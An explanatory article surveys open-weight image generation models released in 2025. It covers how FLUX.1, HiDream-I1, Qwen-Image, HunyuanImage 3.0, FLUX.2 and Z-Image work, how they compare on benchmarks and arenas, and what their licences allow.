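# Open image generation models in 2025: Chinese labs take the lead

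## How image models work, and who published them before 2025

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some companies, such as Midjourney, keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run. These models are called open-weight, whatever their licences allow. By 2024 the best-known open-weight image models came from Europe, first from the British company Stability AI and then from Black Forest Labs in Germany. During 2025 three Chinese companies, HiDream.ai, Alibaba and Tencent, published most of the strong new ones.

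The European and Chinese models work in mostly the same way, so FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, can serve as an example of both. Black Forest Labs (2024) promised a detailed technical report in its launch post but had not published one by mid-2025, when Greenberg's *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) worked out the design from the public code. That account is unofficial and cannot cover the training data, which the company has never disclosed.

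### From prompt to pixels

The prompt first goes through a text encoder, a language model that turns it into numbers. FLUX.1 uses two encoders, CLIP and T5. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, condenses the whole prompt into a single list of numbers. T5, a Google model trained on text alone, produces a separate list for each token (a word or part of a word), up to 512 tokens. CLIP's single list keeps only the gist, so FLUX.1 relies on T5 for the details of a long prompt.

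*ELLA* (2024) shows how much the encoder matters. It froze the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model that relied on CLIP, and fed it text encoded by a version of T5 through a small trained connector. The score on a test of long prompts rose from 63.2 to 71.7, though some of that gain may come from the unusually detailed captions used to train the connector.

On the image side, the first step is compression by an autoencoder (VAE), a network that shrinks an image into a smaller grid, the latent, and can restore the image from it. A colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has three values per pixel, or 3,145,728 numbers. FLUX.1's autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, according to Greenberg and *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025), and stores 16 numbers at each position. The latent for this image is therefore 128 × 128 × 16, or 262,144 numbers, a twelfth of the original. Autoencoders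 of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 era stored only four numbers per position, according to the model notes in *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), and so had less room for fine detail.

FLUX.1 then packs each 2 × 2 patch of the latent into one token, as *Lotus-2* (2025) describes. That leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 image tokens of 64 numbers each. Cutting the raw pixels into 2 × 2 patches would give 262,144 tokens, 64 times as many. Because a transformer compares every token with every other, it would have 4,096 times as many pairs to compare.

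The diffusion transformer (DiT) generates the image by refining a latent of random noise over several steps, guided by the encoded prompt. In FLUX.1, the tokens first pass through 19 dual-stream blocks, where text and image tokens have separate weights and interact only in the attention operation, which compares tokens with one another. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) introduced this layout for Stable Diffusion 3 in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, arguing that text and images are quite different things to represent. The tokens then pass through a series of single-stream blocks, where text and image tokens form one sequence and share one set of weights. This takes fewer parameters but makes the processing less specific to each kind of token. Black Forest Labs has not explained why it combines the two types of block; Greenberg guesses that the single-stream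 blocks were an efficient way to add capacity. After the last step, the autoencoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

### Flow matching

The transformer has to learn which way to push the noise, and flow matching is the training method that most of these models use for it. Take a sample of noise X_0 and a real image X_1, and draw a straight line between them. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the point on the line is

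X_t = (1 − t)X_0 + tX_1

and the velocity along it is constant, X_1 − X_0. During training the network receives the mixture X_t, the time t and the encoded prompt y, and it predicts a velocity u. The loss, in the form that *HiDream-I1* (2025) gives, is the average of the squared error:

L = average of ‖u(X_t, y, t) − (X_1 − X_0)‖²

For example, suppose the noise is a single number, −1, and the image value is 3. The velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. Halfway along, at t = ½, the mixture is 1, and a network that predicts a velocity of 3.5 there has a loss of (4 − 3.5)² = 0.25. To generate the image value with the correct velocity, start at −1 and take four steps of one quarter. Each step adds ¼ × 4 = 1, so the value moves to 0, 1, 2 and then 3. A real model does the same for all 262,144 numbers of the latent at once.

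In this toy case, one big step would have worked as well as four. Esser and colleagues give this as the appeal of straight paths, because every step is a full run of the network and a curved path needs many steps. Real models still need many steps because different pairs can produce the same mixture, and the network's input doesn't show which pair it came from. For example, noise of 1 and an image value of 1 also give a mixture of 1 at the halfway point, but with a velocity of 0. If both pairs are equally common, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their velocities, 2, which is wrong for both. The paths a model follows therefore bend even though every training path was straight. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) points out that even a perfect network would have this problem.

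Straight paths also didn't automatically improve results. Esser and colleagues trained 61 variants on each of two datasets and ranked them by image quality and how well the images matched the text. Plain straight-line training had an average rank of 5.67, behind an older method that predicts the noise (2.88). The best variant, at 1.54, was straight-line training that drew its values of t mostly from the middle of the range. Near either end, the best prediction is close to a fixed average, so the harder predictions are in the middle.

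### Mixture of experts, distillation and LoRA

An ordinary transformer block passes every token through the same feed-forward network. A mixture of experts (MoE) has several such networks, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model have far more parameters without a matching rise in computation, although all of them still have to fit in memory. HiDream-I1 uses MoE, while FLUX.1 does not.

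Distillation trains one model to imitate another that is slower or larger. Black Forest Labs applied two forms of it to its best model, FLUX.1 [pro]. Image models usually run twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference between the two results so that the image follows the prompt more closely. Guidance distillation trained FLUX.1 [dev] to produce the exaggerated result in a single run. Timestep distillation trained FLUX.1 [schnell] to generate an image in one to four steps, while Greenberg used 50 steps for [dev]. According to Greenberg, the faster model loses some fine detail and some fidelity to the prompt.

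A LoRA is a small add-on file that teaches a finished model a new subject or style. Its maker leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large one. FLUX.1's tokens are 3,072 numbers wide, and a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix holds about 9.4 million numbers. If the thin matrices are 16 wide, the LoRA's maker trains only about 98,000 numbers in their place. A hobbyist can do this with one graphics card. Training a LoRA requires access to the model's weights, which is a large part of why people care about open-weight models.

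### What the scores measure

Developers of image models usually cite two automatic benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses simple templates to produce 553 short prompts in six groups: one object, two objects, a number of objects, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with a colour each. Object-detection software checks each picture, and the score is the share of correct pictures, averaged over the six groups. On 1,200 test images, the software's verdicts matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

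That was good enough in 2023, when the best model placed two objects correctly in only 15% of cases, but it is a poor guide to strong models. By March 2026, *RAISE* (2026) had reached 0.94 out of 1 with a method that checks and redraws its own pictures. *EPIC* (2026) then looked at 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as failures, and the language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. The audit covers only one method's output and uses one machine to check another, but it suggests that differences of a few hundredths near the top reflect the detector as much as the models.

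*ELLA* introduced DPG-Bench, which tests models on long descriptions. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, which average 67 words, and people checked them. The model being tested generates four images for each prompt, and a second model judges them by answering questions about what they contain. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 63.2, its successor SDXL 74.7 and DALL-E 3 83.5. The automatic judge is the weak spot here too, and *DynEval* (2026) documents images that it scores wrongly.

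Neither benchmark measures whether people like the picture, but an arena rating does. Visitors to a voting site, such as the one Artificial Analysis runs, see a prompt and two images without the models' names and choose one. A statistical fit turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. Ratings from different sites cannot be compared, and a model's standing falls as better ones arrive. FLUX.1 [dev] was near the top in 2024 and ranked 74th on the site Arena in 2026.

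### Open weights and open source

The licence on a model's downloadable weights determines what a user may do with them. Apache 2.0, which covers FLUX.1 [schnell], and MIT are ordinary open-source software licences. They let anyone use, change and sell the model, as long as copies keep the licence notice. A non-commercial licence, like that of FLUX.1 [dev], permits research and hobby use, but businesses need to buy a separate licence from the company.

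Company "community" licences fall in between. Stability AI's is free until a user's annual revenue passes $1 million, according to its *License Update*. One database of software licences lists the licence text (Stability AI, 2024) under "Proprietary Free", which is about right. Tencent also has a community licence, shown beside its model's name in LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025). The original Stable Diffusion had a different kind of licence, OpenRAIL-M, which allows commercial use but forbids certain purposes, including breaking the law and generating false information, as the programmer Simon Willison (2022) noted.

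Even an Apache 2.0 licence on the weights does not make a model open source in the strict sense. In its *Stable Diffusion* entry, the European Open Source AI Index assesses whether open licences also cover the data and the training code. FLUX.1 [schnell] fails that test because nobody outside the company knows what it was trained on.

### From Stable Diffusion to FLUX.1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Like DALL-E before it, the model made pictures from text, but users could now download the entire model. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, it needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on a good home computer. The software included a filter for unwanted images, and users could change the filter's settings.

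SDXL followed on 26 July 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that day. Its base model had 3.5 billion parameters, generated images of 1024 by 1024 pixels and ran on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. Stability AI's *Announcing SDXL 1.0* also advertised that users could easily make LoRAs for it.

In March 2024 Esser and colleagues, then at Stability AI, described the company's next model, Stable Diffusion 3, whose largest version had 8 billion parameters. On 12 June the company published a version with 2 billion, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* promised realistic hands and faces, thanks in part to a new 16-channel autoencoder, but users got images of mangled bodies. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) collected examples, including one from a prompt for a person napping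 in a living room, though it also reported that the model wrote legible text.

Companies had built pornography generators on earlier versions, and some users suspected that Stability AI had censored the new model so heavily that it could no longer draw bodies correctly. The company did not confirm this, but its own explanation, that some poses and words were too rare in the training data, is compatible with it.

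The licence annoyed people as well. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024) reported that small businesses had to pay from $20 a month. Stability AI dropped the fee in July. It also promised a much better model within weeks, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 did not arrive until 22 October, when it already had competitors.

On 1 August 2024 three of the Stable Diffusion 3 researchers, Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and Andreas Blattmann, launched Black Forest Labs with $31 million from investors and a finished product, FLUX.1. All three versions had 12 billion parameters, six times as many as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. According to *Out of the Black Forest*, about 800 people compared them with rival models, and FLUX.1 [pro] came first on visual quality, with 1060 points to 1031 for Stability AI's best closed model. If the usual Elo scale applies, that is a narrow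 lead, with a win rate of about 54%. The change was much bigger for people who wanted a model they could download, because FLUX.1 [dev], which came second, had downloadable weights.

On 3 October 2024, Black Forest Labs released its best model yet, the faster FLUX1.1 [pro], without public weights. Willison (2024), in *Announcing FLUX1.1 [pro] and the BFL API*, thought the company had found a workable business in giving away its smallest model, allowing non-commercial use of the middle one, and selling the top one.

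The closest thing to a ranking for January 2025 is Swiftask's *Top text-to-image AI models*, an undated list that must be later than October 2024 because it includes Stable Diffusion 3.5. Closed models hold the first five places: Recraft V3, FLUX1.1 [pro], FLUX.1 [pro], Midjourney v6.1 and Ideogram v2. The highest-ranked open-weight model, FLUX.1 [dev], is sixth, and two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 are ninth and tenth. Chinese developers had also published model weights. HKU Business School's *Text-to-Image Models* includes Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT, Zhipu AI's CogView3-Plus and DeepSeek's Janus-Pro in its comparison, but Swiftask's top ten has none of them, nor any model with an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence.

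## April to September 2025: five releases

Between April and September 2025, HiDream.ai, Alibaba and Tencent each published a large image model with downloadable weights. In the same months, Black Forest Labs published an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, and a volunteer retrained one of the company's older models to make Chroma. HiDream-I1, Chroma and Alibaba's Qwen-Image came with ordinary open-source licences.

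| Model | Weights published (2025) | Parameters | Licence | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-I1 | 7 April | 17 billion | MIT | 34 GB |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | June | 12 billion | Non-commercial | 24 GB |
| Chroma1 | around August | 8.9 billion | Apache 2.0 | 18 GB |
| Qwen-Image | 4 August | 20 billion | Apache 2.0 | 40 GB |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 28 September | 80 billion (13 billion active) | Tencent community licence | 160 GB |

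The memory figures assume two bytes per parameter, the usual precision, and leave out separate text encoders. The best graphics cards for home computers had 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory in 2025, so several of these models did not fit on them as published. Many users store each parameter in one byte instead, which halves the memory needed and slightly reduces quality. ComfyUI, a program for running image models, uses text encoders shrunk this way for HiDream-I1.

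### HiDream-I1

HiDream-I1 has the same general layout as FLUX.1, with dual-stream blocks followed by single-stream blocks, but each block uses a mixture of experts instead of a single feed-forward network. Each block also has one shared expert that processes every token.

The model has four text encoders. Two are versions of CLIP adapted to longer prompts, the third is T5, and the fourth is Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta. HiDream.ai used the outputs of several of Llama's middle layers as well as its last layer. *HiDream-I1* argues that fine details of meaning often fade by the last layer.

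Much of this Chinese model comes from Western companies. OpenAI invented CLIP, Google made T5, Meta made Llama, and the autoencoder comes from FLUX.1 [schnell]. HiDream.ai trained the transformer, and the MIT licence covers only that part. According to the model page *HiDream I1 Dev*, users must follow the other companies' terms for the rest.

For training data, HiDream.ai combined images from the web with its own, removed about 20% as duplicates or near-duplicates, and captioned the rest with a vision-language model. The transformer then trained for 600,000 steps on images of up to 256 × 256 pixels, which need the least compute, followed by 200,000 steps at 512 and 200,000 at 1,024.

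The model has three versions. Full takes about 50 steps, or about 100 runs of the network if each step is run with and without the prompt. Dev is guidance-distilled and takes 28 steps with one run each. Fast takes 16 steps according to ComfyUI, but 14 according to the paper's abstract. To train the two faster versions, HiDream.ai added a second network that tries to distinguish their pictures from real ones. This pushes them to keep the sharp edges and small details that distilled models tend to lose.

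On GenEval, HiDream-I1 scored 0.83, against 0.66 for FLUX.1 [dev] and 0.67 for DALL-E 3. Its biggest gain over FLUX.1 [dev] was in placing objects relative to one another (0.60 against 0.22), though DeepSeek's Janus-Pro scored 0.79 there. On DPG-Bench, its lead over FLUX.1 [dev] was narrower, 85.9 to 83.8. HiDream.ai also reported the best score for human preference, as predicted by a model trained on what people would choose.

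HiDream.ai also turned the model into an image editor called HiDream-E1, using 5 million examples that each contained a source picture, an instruction and the edited result. It placed the latents of the source and the result side by side, like two halves of one wide picture, and trained the network to fill in the second half.

### FLUX.1 Kontext

People used to use a LoRA to keep one person or product recognisable across several pictures. With FLUX.1 Kontext, a user supplies one picture and an instruction, such as "put the woman in a snowy street", and gets a new picture of the same woman. Black Forest Labs began selling access to the [pro] and [max] versions in late May 2025 and published the weights of [dev] in June.

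*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method for using a source picture. The autoencoder turns the source picture into tokens, which follow the noisy tokens of the new picture in the transformer's input. Each token has three position numbers, for its picture, row and column. The token at row 10, column 20 of the new picture has the position (0, 10, 20), and its counterpart in the source has (1, 10, 20). The attention operation can then match the two places without confusing the two pictures. Without a source picture, there are no extra tokens and the model works as an ordinary text-to-image model.

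The source and the result can have different sizes, and in principle the same method works for several source pictures. It needs more computation, because two pictures of 1024 × 1024 pixels make 8,192 image tokens instead of 4,096, and so four times as many pairs of tokens to compare. Black Forest Labs also tried adding the source to each of the new picture's tokens as extra numbers, which would have avoided this increase, but early results were worse.

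Kontext's training started from a finished FLUX.1 model and used millions of examples. The company trained the [pro] version, which it kept on its own servers, to both generate and edit images. It trained the downloadable [dev] version only on editing, to make it as good as possible at that.

To test the models, Black Forest Labs built KontextBench, a set of 1,026 pairs of a picture and an instruction collected from real users. The largest group, 416 pairs, covers local changes such as a new colour for a car. In the company's human evaluation, [max] and [pro] came first for local edits, text edits and keeping a character recognisable. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 was better at changes to the whole picture, and Runway's Gen-4 was better at copying a style. Kontext took 3 to 5 seconds per picture and was up to ten times faster than GPT Image 1.

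Batifol and colleagues also show some of the model's failures. Asked to move a coffee to the left, the model added milk foam and didn't move the mug. After six edits in a row, a picture could have visible flaws. Chinese instructions were a much bigger problem. On a test Alibaba later ran with GPT-4.1 as the judge, Kontext [pro] scored 6.56 out of 10 with English instructions and 1.23 with Chinese ones.

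### Chroma

FLUX.1 [schnell] was the weakest of the three original FLUX models but the only one with an Apache 2.0 licence, which let anyone retrain it and publish the result without Black Forest Labs' permission. A developer known as lodestones did so with donated money and kept the training logs public.

The aim was a "fully uncensored" model that no company controlled, with the "missing anatomical concepts" put back. The training set had 5 million images, which lodestones chose from 20 million. It contained anime, furry art (drawings of animal characters with human traits), other art, and photographs.

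To make Chroma, lodestones first cut FLUX.1 from 12 billion parameters to 8.9 billion. *Chroma* explains that FLUX.1 uses 3.3 billion parameters for layers that encode how far denoising has progressed and pass on CLIP's summary of the prompt. When lodestones replaced the summary with zeros, the pictures barely changed. The layers then had only the denoising progress to process, a single number between 0 and 1. lodestones replaced these layers with a network of 250 million parameters, trained for a day on one consumer graphics card. Chroma doesn't use CLIP and relies on T5 alone to encode the prompt.

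lodestones also changed the training in three ways:

- FLUX.1 fills up short prompts with empty tokens, and the network gave these so much attention that they drowned out the words. Chroma ignores all of them except one. Ignoring every one of them produced blurry pictures, because the original model had learned to expect them.
- FLUX.1's training drew most of its values of t from the middle of the range. Over a long run the network met the two ends so rarely that the loss jumped whenever it did, so Chroma's training visits the ends more often.
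- Ordinary flow matching pairs noise and images at random. Chroma's training picks better pairs within each batch.

The toy example from the explanation of flow matching shows why the pairing helps. There, noise of −1 went to 3 and noise of 1 went to 1, so both mixtures were 1 at the halfway point. If −1 goes to 1 and 1 goes to 3 instead, the halfway points are 0 and 2, and the velocity is 2 for both. Real images have far too many dimensions for such a clean result, but less ambiguity should still speed up learning.

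Partway through, Chroma's training had used over 6,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, or about $15,000 worth at a rental price of $2.50 an hour each. The final cost is not public. *Chroma1-Base*, by lodestones, reports that an anonymous donor paid for the main training run and the data collection.

Retraining also undid some of the distillation. FLUX.1 [schnell] needs one to four steps, while the sample code for Chroma1-Base uses 40. A separate version, Chroma1-Flash, is for users who want speed. Neither model page gives benchmark scores, so it is hard to compare Chroma with HiDream-I1 or FLUX.1 [schnell]. Chroma was the easiest of the five models to run at home.

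### Qwen-Image

Image models had long been bad at rendering text, especially in Chinese. English has only 26 letters, most of which appear in a typical photograph of a street, while many of the thousands of Chinese characters rarely appear in photographs. This was the main problem Alibaba's Qwen team set out to solve, and *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) explains the team's approach.

The first improvement was to the autoencoder, because a model can't draw small letters that its autoencoder blurs. The team took the autoencoder from Wan 2.1, Alibaba's video model, and retrained its decoder, the half that reconstructs images, on documents, slides and posters. On pictures full of text, PSNR, the usual measure of accuracy, rose to 36.6 decibels, compared with 32.7 for FLUX.1's autoencoder. This means the retrained autoencoder's squared error was about 40% of FLUX.1's. On ordinary photographs,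 the two were nearly equal.

The second was synthetic training images, which made up about 5% of a collection of billions. The team made them with ordinary software rather than other image models, which it considered too prone to garbled text. The simplest kind shows a paragraph on a plain background, and the team discarded any paragraph containing a character the font lacked. Another kind shows text on paper or a wooden board, pasted into a realistic scene. For the third kind, a program filled slide and app-screen templates with new text, which taught the model about layout.

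The order of training also mattered. The model learned first from images without text, then from images with short, simple text, and finally from images with whole paragraphs, while the resolution rose from 256 to 640 and then 1,328 pixels. The idea is that the model should learn what objects such as shop signs look like before it learns to render the text on them.

Alibaba compared the result with closed and open models. The figures are percentages, and higher is better.

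| Test | Qwen-Image | GPT Image 1 | Seedream 3.0 | FLUX.1 [dev] | HiDream-I1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, several short texts per picture | 82.9 | 85.7 | 59.2 | 49.7 | – |
| Long English text | 94.3 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 60.7 | 54.3 |
| Long Chinese text | 94.6 | 61.9 | 87.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Single Chinese characters | 58.3 | 36.1 | 33.1 | – | – |

Qwen-Image came close to OpenAI's GPT Image 1 at writing English text and beat every other model tested at Chinese, including Seedream 3.0 from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. HiDream-I1, also from a Chinese developer, could hardly write Chinese at all. The last test is Alibaba's own and covers 8,105 characters. Qwen-Image drew 97% of the 3,500 most common ones correctly but only 6% of the 1,605 rarest, so the synthetic images had not solved the problem of rare characters.

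The transformer has 20 billion parameters, all in dual-stream blocks, and a single text encoder, Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. Because this encoder also accepts pictures, Qwen-Image can process the source picture in two ways when it edits. Qwen2.5-VL converts the picture into tokens describing its content, which are combined with the instruction. The autoencoder converts it into tokens recording its appearance, which are placed after the noisy tokens, as in Kontext, which the Qwen team cites as its inspiration. The team found that the content tokens helped the model follow instructions and the appearance tokens helped it keep the rest of the picture unchanged. On the editing test that Kontext [pro] had failed in Chinese, Qwen-Image scored 7.56 in English and 7.52 in Chinese.

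It scored 0.87 on GenEval, and 0.91 after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for pictures that a second model rates highly. Such scores depend a good deal on who reports them. HiDream.ai reported a GenEval score of 0.74 for a rival model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while Alibaba reported 0.62 for the same model.

Alibaba also set up a voting site, AI Arena, with over 200 evaluators and at least 10,000 comparisons per model. Qwen-Image came third of six and was the only open-weight model. It was 30 points behind Google's Imagen 4 Ultra, which means it would win about 46% of their comparisons, and over 30 points ahead of GPT Image 1 and Kontext [pro]. Although Alibaba ran the site, it left out prompts with Chinese text, where its model would have won easily.

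### HunyuanImage 3.0

HiDream.ai and Alibaba used a language model to encode the prompt and trained a separate transformer to generate the image. Tencent instead used the language model itself to generate the image, starting with Hunyuan-A13B, a text model with 64 experts. Eight of these experts and a shared network process each token, so the model uses only 13 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time. ComfyUI Wiki's *Tencent Announces Hunyuan Image 3.0 Release* (2025) described Hunyuan Image 3.0 as the largest open-source text-to-image model in the world.

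To handle pictures, Tencent attached an autoencoder and a vision encoder, each with a small network that converts its output into the form of the model's word tokens. The autoencoder shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of 16 and stores 32 numbers per position. A 1024 × 1024 picture becomes 4,096 tokens, as in FLUX.1, but with half as many numbers per token and without packing patches together. According to *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), this gave better pictures than the usual two-stage compression.

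The model still generates text one token at a time, but it refines all the tokens of a picture together, starting from noise, as a diffusion transformer does. Text and image tokens therefore need different attention rules. A text token can attend only to what came before it, while an image token can also attend to all the other tokens of the same picture, because the parts of a picture have no set order.

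Tencent started with over 10 billion images and kept nearly 5 billion after removing unsuitable ones, including blurry, watermarked and AI-generated images. It continued training the model to write text and describe images while teaching it to generate them. Tencent later counted which experts handled which tokens and found that those in the deeper layers had increasingly specialised in either text or images, although nobody had assigned them these roles.

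Because the model can also write text, Tencent trained it to reason in words about what a vague prompt calls for, write a fuller description and then draw the image from that. But the weights released in September 2025 could only generate images from text. The version with reasoning and editing followed in January 2026, according to Hugging Face's *hy3.0 mlx q8*.

Tencent had over 100 professional evaluators compare HunyuanImage 3.0 with four other models on 1,000 prompts. Each model had one attempt per prompt, and the evaluators marked HunyuanImage 3.0's picture as better, the same or worse. The usual score for this method is the share of wins minus the share of losses. HunyuanImage 3.0 led Tencent's previous model by 14.1 points, GPT Image by 5.0, Google's Nano Banana by 2.6 and ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 by 1.2. Chance alone can move a result from 1,000 prompts by up to about six points,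 so HunyuanImage 3.0 clearly improved on its predecessor and was roughly level with the three closed models.

Better evidence came from outside the company. On 3 October, HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked first in LMArena's blind votes, Pandaily's *Tencent Hunyuan Image 3.0* reported. It beat Nano Banana, Imagen 4 Ultra and Seedream 4.0, according to DeepLearning.AI's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Uses Reinforcement Learning and Thinking Tokens to Better Understand Prompts*. Nine months earlier, the best open-weight model on Swiftask's list had been sixth. Votes like these have a known weakness, though. Batifol and colleagues argue that people asked simply which picture they prefer tend to choose strong colours, blurred backgrounds and centred subjects, a look the researchers call "bakeyness".

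Few people could run the new leader at home, because all 80 billion parameters have to fit in memory. The installation notes in Replicate's *hunyuan image 3* list a minimum of three graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, preferably four, and 170 gigabytes of disk space. A later revision of Tencent's report describes a version pruned to 20 billion parameters, which fits on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

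## From November 2025: FLUX.2, Z-Image and the reasons for the Chinese lead

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 on 25 November 2025, two months after Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0. Alibaba published Z-Image within days. The downloadable version of FLUX.2 was nearly three times the size of FLUX.1, while Z-Image was about half FLUX.1's size.

### FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) describes a family of models that generate and edit images at up to 4 megapixels. They accept up to ten reference images, so a user can combine a person, a jacket and a room from different photographs. The company sold access to [pro] and [flex] and published the weights of [dev], which has 32 billion parameters.

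FLUX.2 replaces CLIP and T5 with a single text encoder, a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from the French company Mistral. Black Forest Labs says this gives FLUX.2 more knowledge of the real world. Together, the encoder and the transformer have 56 billion parameters, which take up 112 gigabytes at two bytes each. The University of Virginia's *image generation guide* lists about 64 gigabytes for [dev], which covers only the transformer, and 18 to 20 gigabytes at four bits per parameter.

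Reference images increase the computation needed to generate a picture. If each image takes 4,096 tokens, as in FLUX.1, a new picture with ten references takes 45,056. The transformer then has to compare 121 times as many pairs of tokens as it would without references.

Black Forest Labs also trained a new autoencoder from scratch. A good latent should be small, restore the picture accurately and be easy for the transformer to learn to generate, but these aims conflict. The company published the autoencoder under Apache 2.0, so other developers can build models around it. HiDream-I1 and Z-Image already use an autoencoder from FLUX.1.

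The licence for [dev] is non-commercial, like that of its predecessor. In November the company promised a smaller model, [klein], distilled from the large one and licensed under Apache 2.0. [klein] was released in January 2026 in two sizes. The version with 4 billion parameters had the Apache licence, but the 9-billion version was limited to non-commercial use.

### How Z-Image competed with bigger models

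Alibaba's Z-Image has 6.15 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. *Z-Image* (2025) presents the model as an alternative to open-weight models that are too big for home computers, including Alibaba's own Qwen-Image.

Z-Image's transformer is single-stream almost throughout. Text and image tokens each pass through two small blocks of their own, then form one sequence and share the same weights in every layer. Qwen-Image has separate weights for text and images in every block, so only about half of its 20 billion parameters process each image token. HunyuanImage 3.0 uses 13 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. Each image token is therefore processed by roughly 6 billion parameters in Z-Image, 10 billion in Qwen-Image and 13 billion in HunyuanImage 3.0, a much smaller gap than the total parameter counts suggest.

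Z-Image also uses fewer parameters for the layers that encode how far denoising has progressed. These layers took up 3.3 billion parameters in FLUX.1, and lodestones removed them to make Chroma. In Z-Image, one shared network compresses this information, and each layer has only a small network to expand it.

A model this small contains less knowledge about the world, so the team used a larger vision-language model, the prompt enhancer, to supply some of what is missing. The enhancer first reasons about the user's prompt and then writes a fuller description. Given a pair of map coordinates, for example, it identifies them as West Lake in Hangzhou and describes the lake. Without that reasoning step, Z-Image wrote the coordinates on the picture. The team left the enhancer unchanged and trained Z-Image on the descriptions it produced. Users who run Z-Image without an enhancer lose that added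 knowledge.

The team also chose its training images carefully. It removed near-duplicates and AI-generated pictures, used a map of related concepts to find subjects with too few examples, and searched for more pictures of things the model drew badly. It did not train on the output of other image models because it feared this would pass on their errors and make the results less varied.

Training took 314,000 hours on H800s, Nvidia's data-centre processors for the Chinese market:

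| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Images of 256 × 256 pixels | 147,500 | $295,000 |
| Mixed sizes, generating and editing together | 142,500 | $285,000 |
| Final training, including distillation | 24,000 | $48,000 |
| Total | 314,000 | $628,000 |

Nearly half the training hours went on small pictures. In FLUX.1's scheme, a 256 × 256 picture makes 256 tokens, a sixteenth of the number for 1024 × 1024, so the model can train on far more examples for the same money. The team believes the model learned most of its basic visual knowledge at this stage, including how to write Chinese. Training on generation and editing together then avoided a separate long run for the editing version. The total covers computing but not salaries, and is a small sum for a company of Alibaba's size.

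The full model needs about 100 runs of the network per picture. Distillation cut this to eight in Z-Image-Turbo. The team started with an existing method, distribution matching distillation, but the pictures lost fine detail and their colours shifted. It then found that the method combined two parts. One trained the fast model to reproduce the effect of guidance, which exaggerates the difference between results with and without the prompt. This part accounted for most of the reduction in steps. The other part kept the fast model's pictures statistically close to the slow model's, which prevented flaws. Tuning the two parts separately restored the detail and the colours.

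The second part also helped when the team added reinforcement learning. It kept the fast model's pictures close to the slow model's, which prevented the fast model from learning to produce nonsense that happened to score well.

Z-Image-Turbo generates a picture in under a second on an H800 and runs on graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory. Its image network takes up about 12 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The text encoder, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, needs another 8, but software can unload it after it processes the prompt.

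The team says Turbo, the fast version, is often better than the full model, but it scored lower on DPG-Bench, with 84.9 against 88.1. Its pictures for the same prompt also vary less. On a test of this variety, Turbo scored 0.139, the full model 0.194 and FLUX.1 [dev] 0.238, so a user who generates ten pictures with Turbo to choose from will get rather similar ones.

### Who led at the end of 2025

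Chinese companies were well ahead in the number of strong releases. HiDream-I1, Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Z-Image all came out in 2025. In December, Meituan, best known for food delivery, released the 6-billion-parameter LongCat-Image, according to The Decoder's *Qwen Image 2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy and PowerPoint slides*. Black Forest Labs published two models, FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] and FLUX.2 [dev].

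Quality is more contested. Black Forest Labs called FLUX.2 [dev] the most powerful open-weight model for generating and editing images, "consistently outperforming all open-weights alternatives by a significant margin". Votes from outside the company don't support that margin, at least for generating pictures from text. WaveSpeedAI's *LM Arena Text-to-Image Rankings 2026* reproduces a ranking in which HunyuanImage 3.0 has 1152 points and FLUX.2 [dev] has 1149, which is a tie. WaveSpeedAI dates the ranking December 2026, almost certainly a mistake for 2025, because it gives the leader, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, 8,871 votes, and the model already had 41,719 by February 2026, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*.

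When Alibaba wrote its report, Z-Image-Turbo ranked eighth overall and first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis, with 1161 points. Alibaba also tested Z-Image against FLUX.2 [dev], with three judges for each of 222 samples. The judges preferred Z-Image in 46.4% of cases and FLUX.2 in 12.6%, and rated the rest equal. That difference is too large to be chance, but Alibaba was testing its own model, and the gap in the public votes is smaller.

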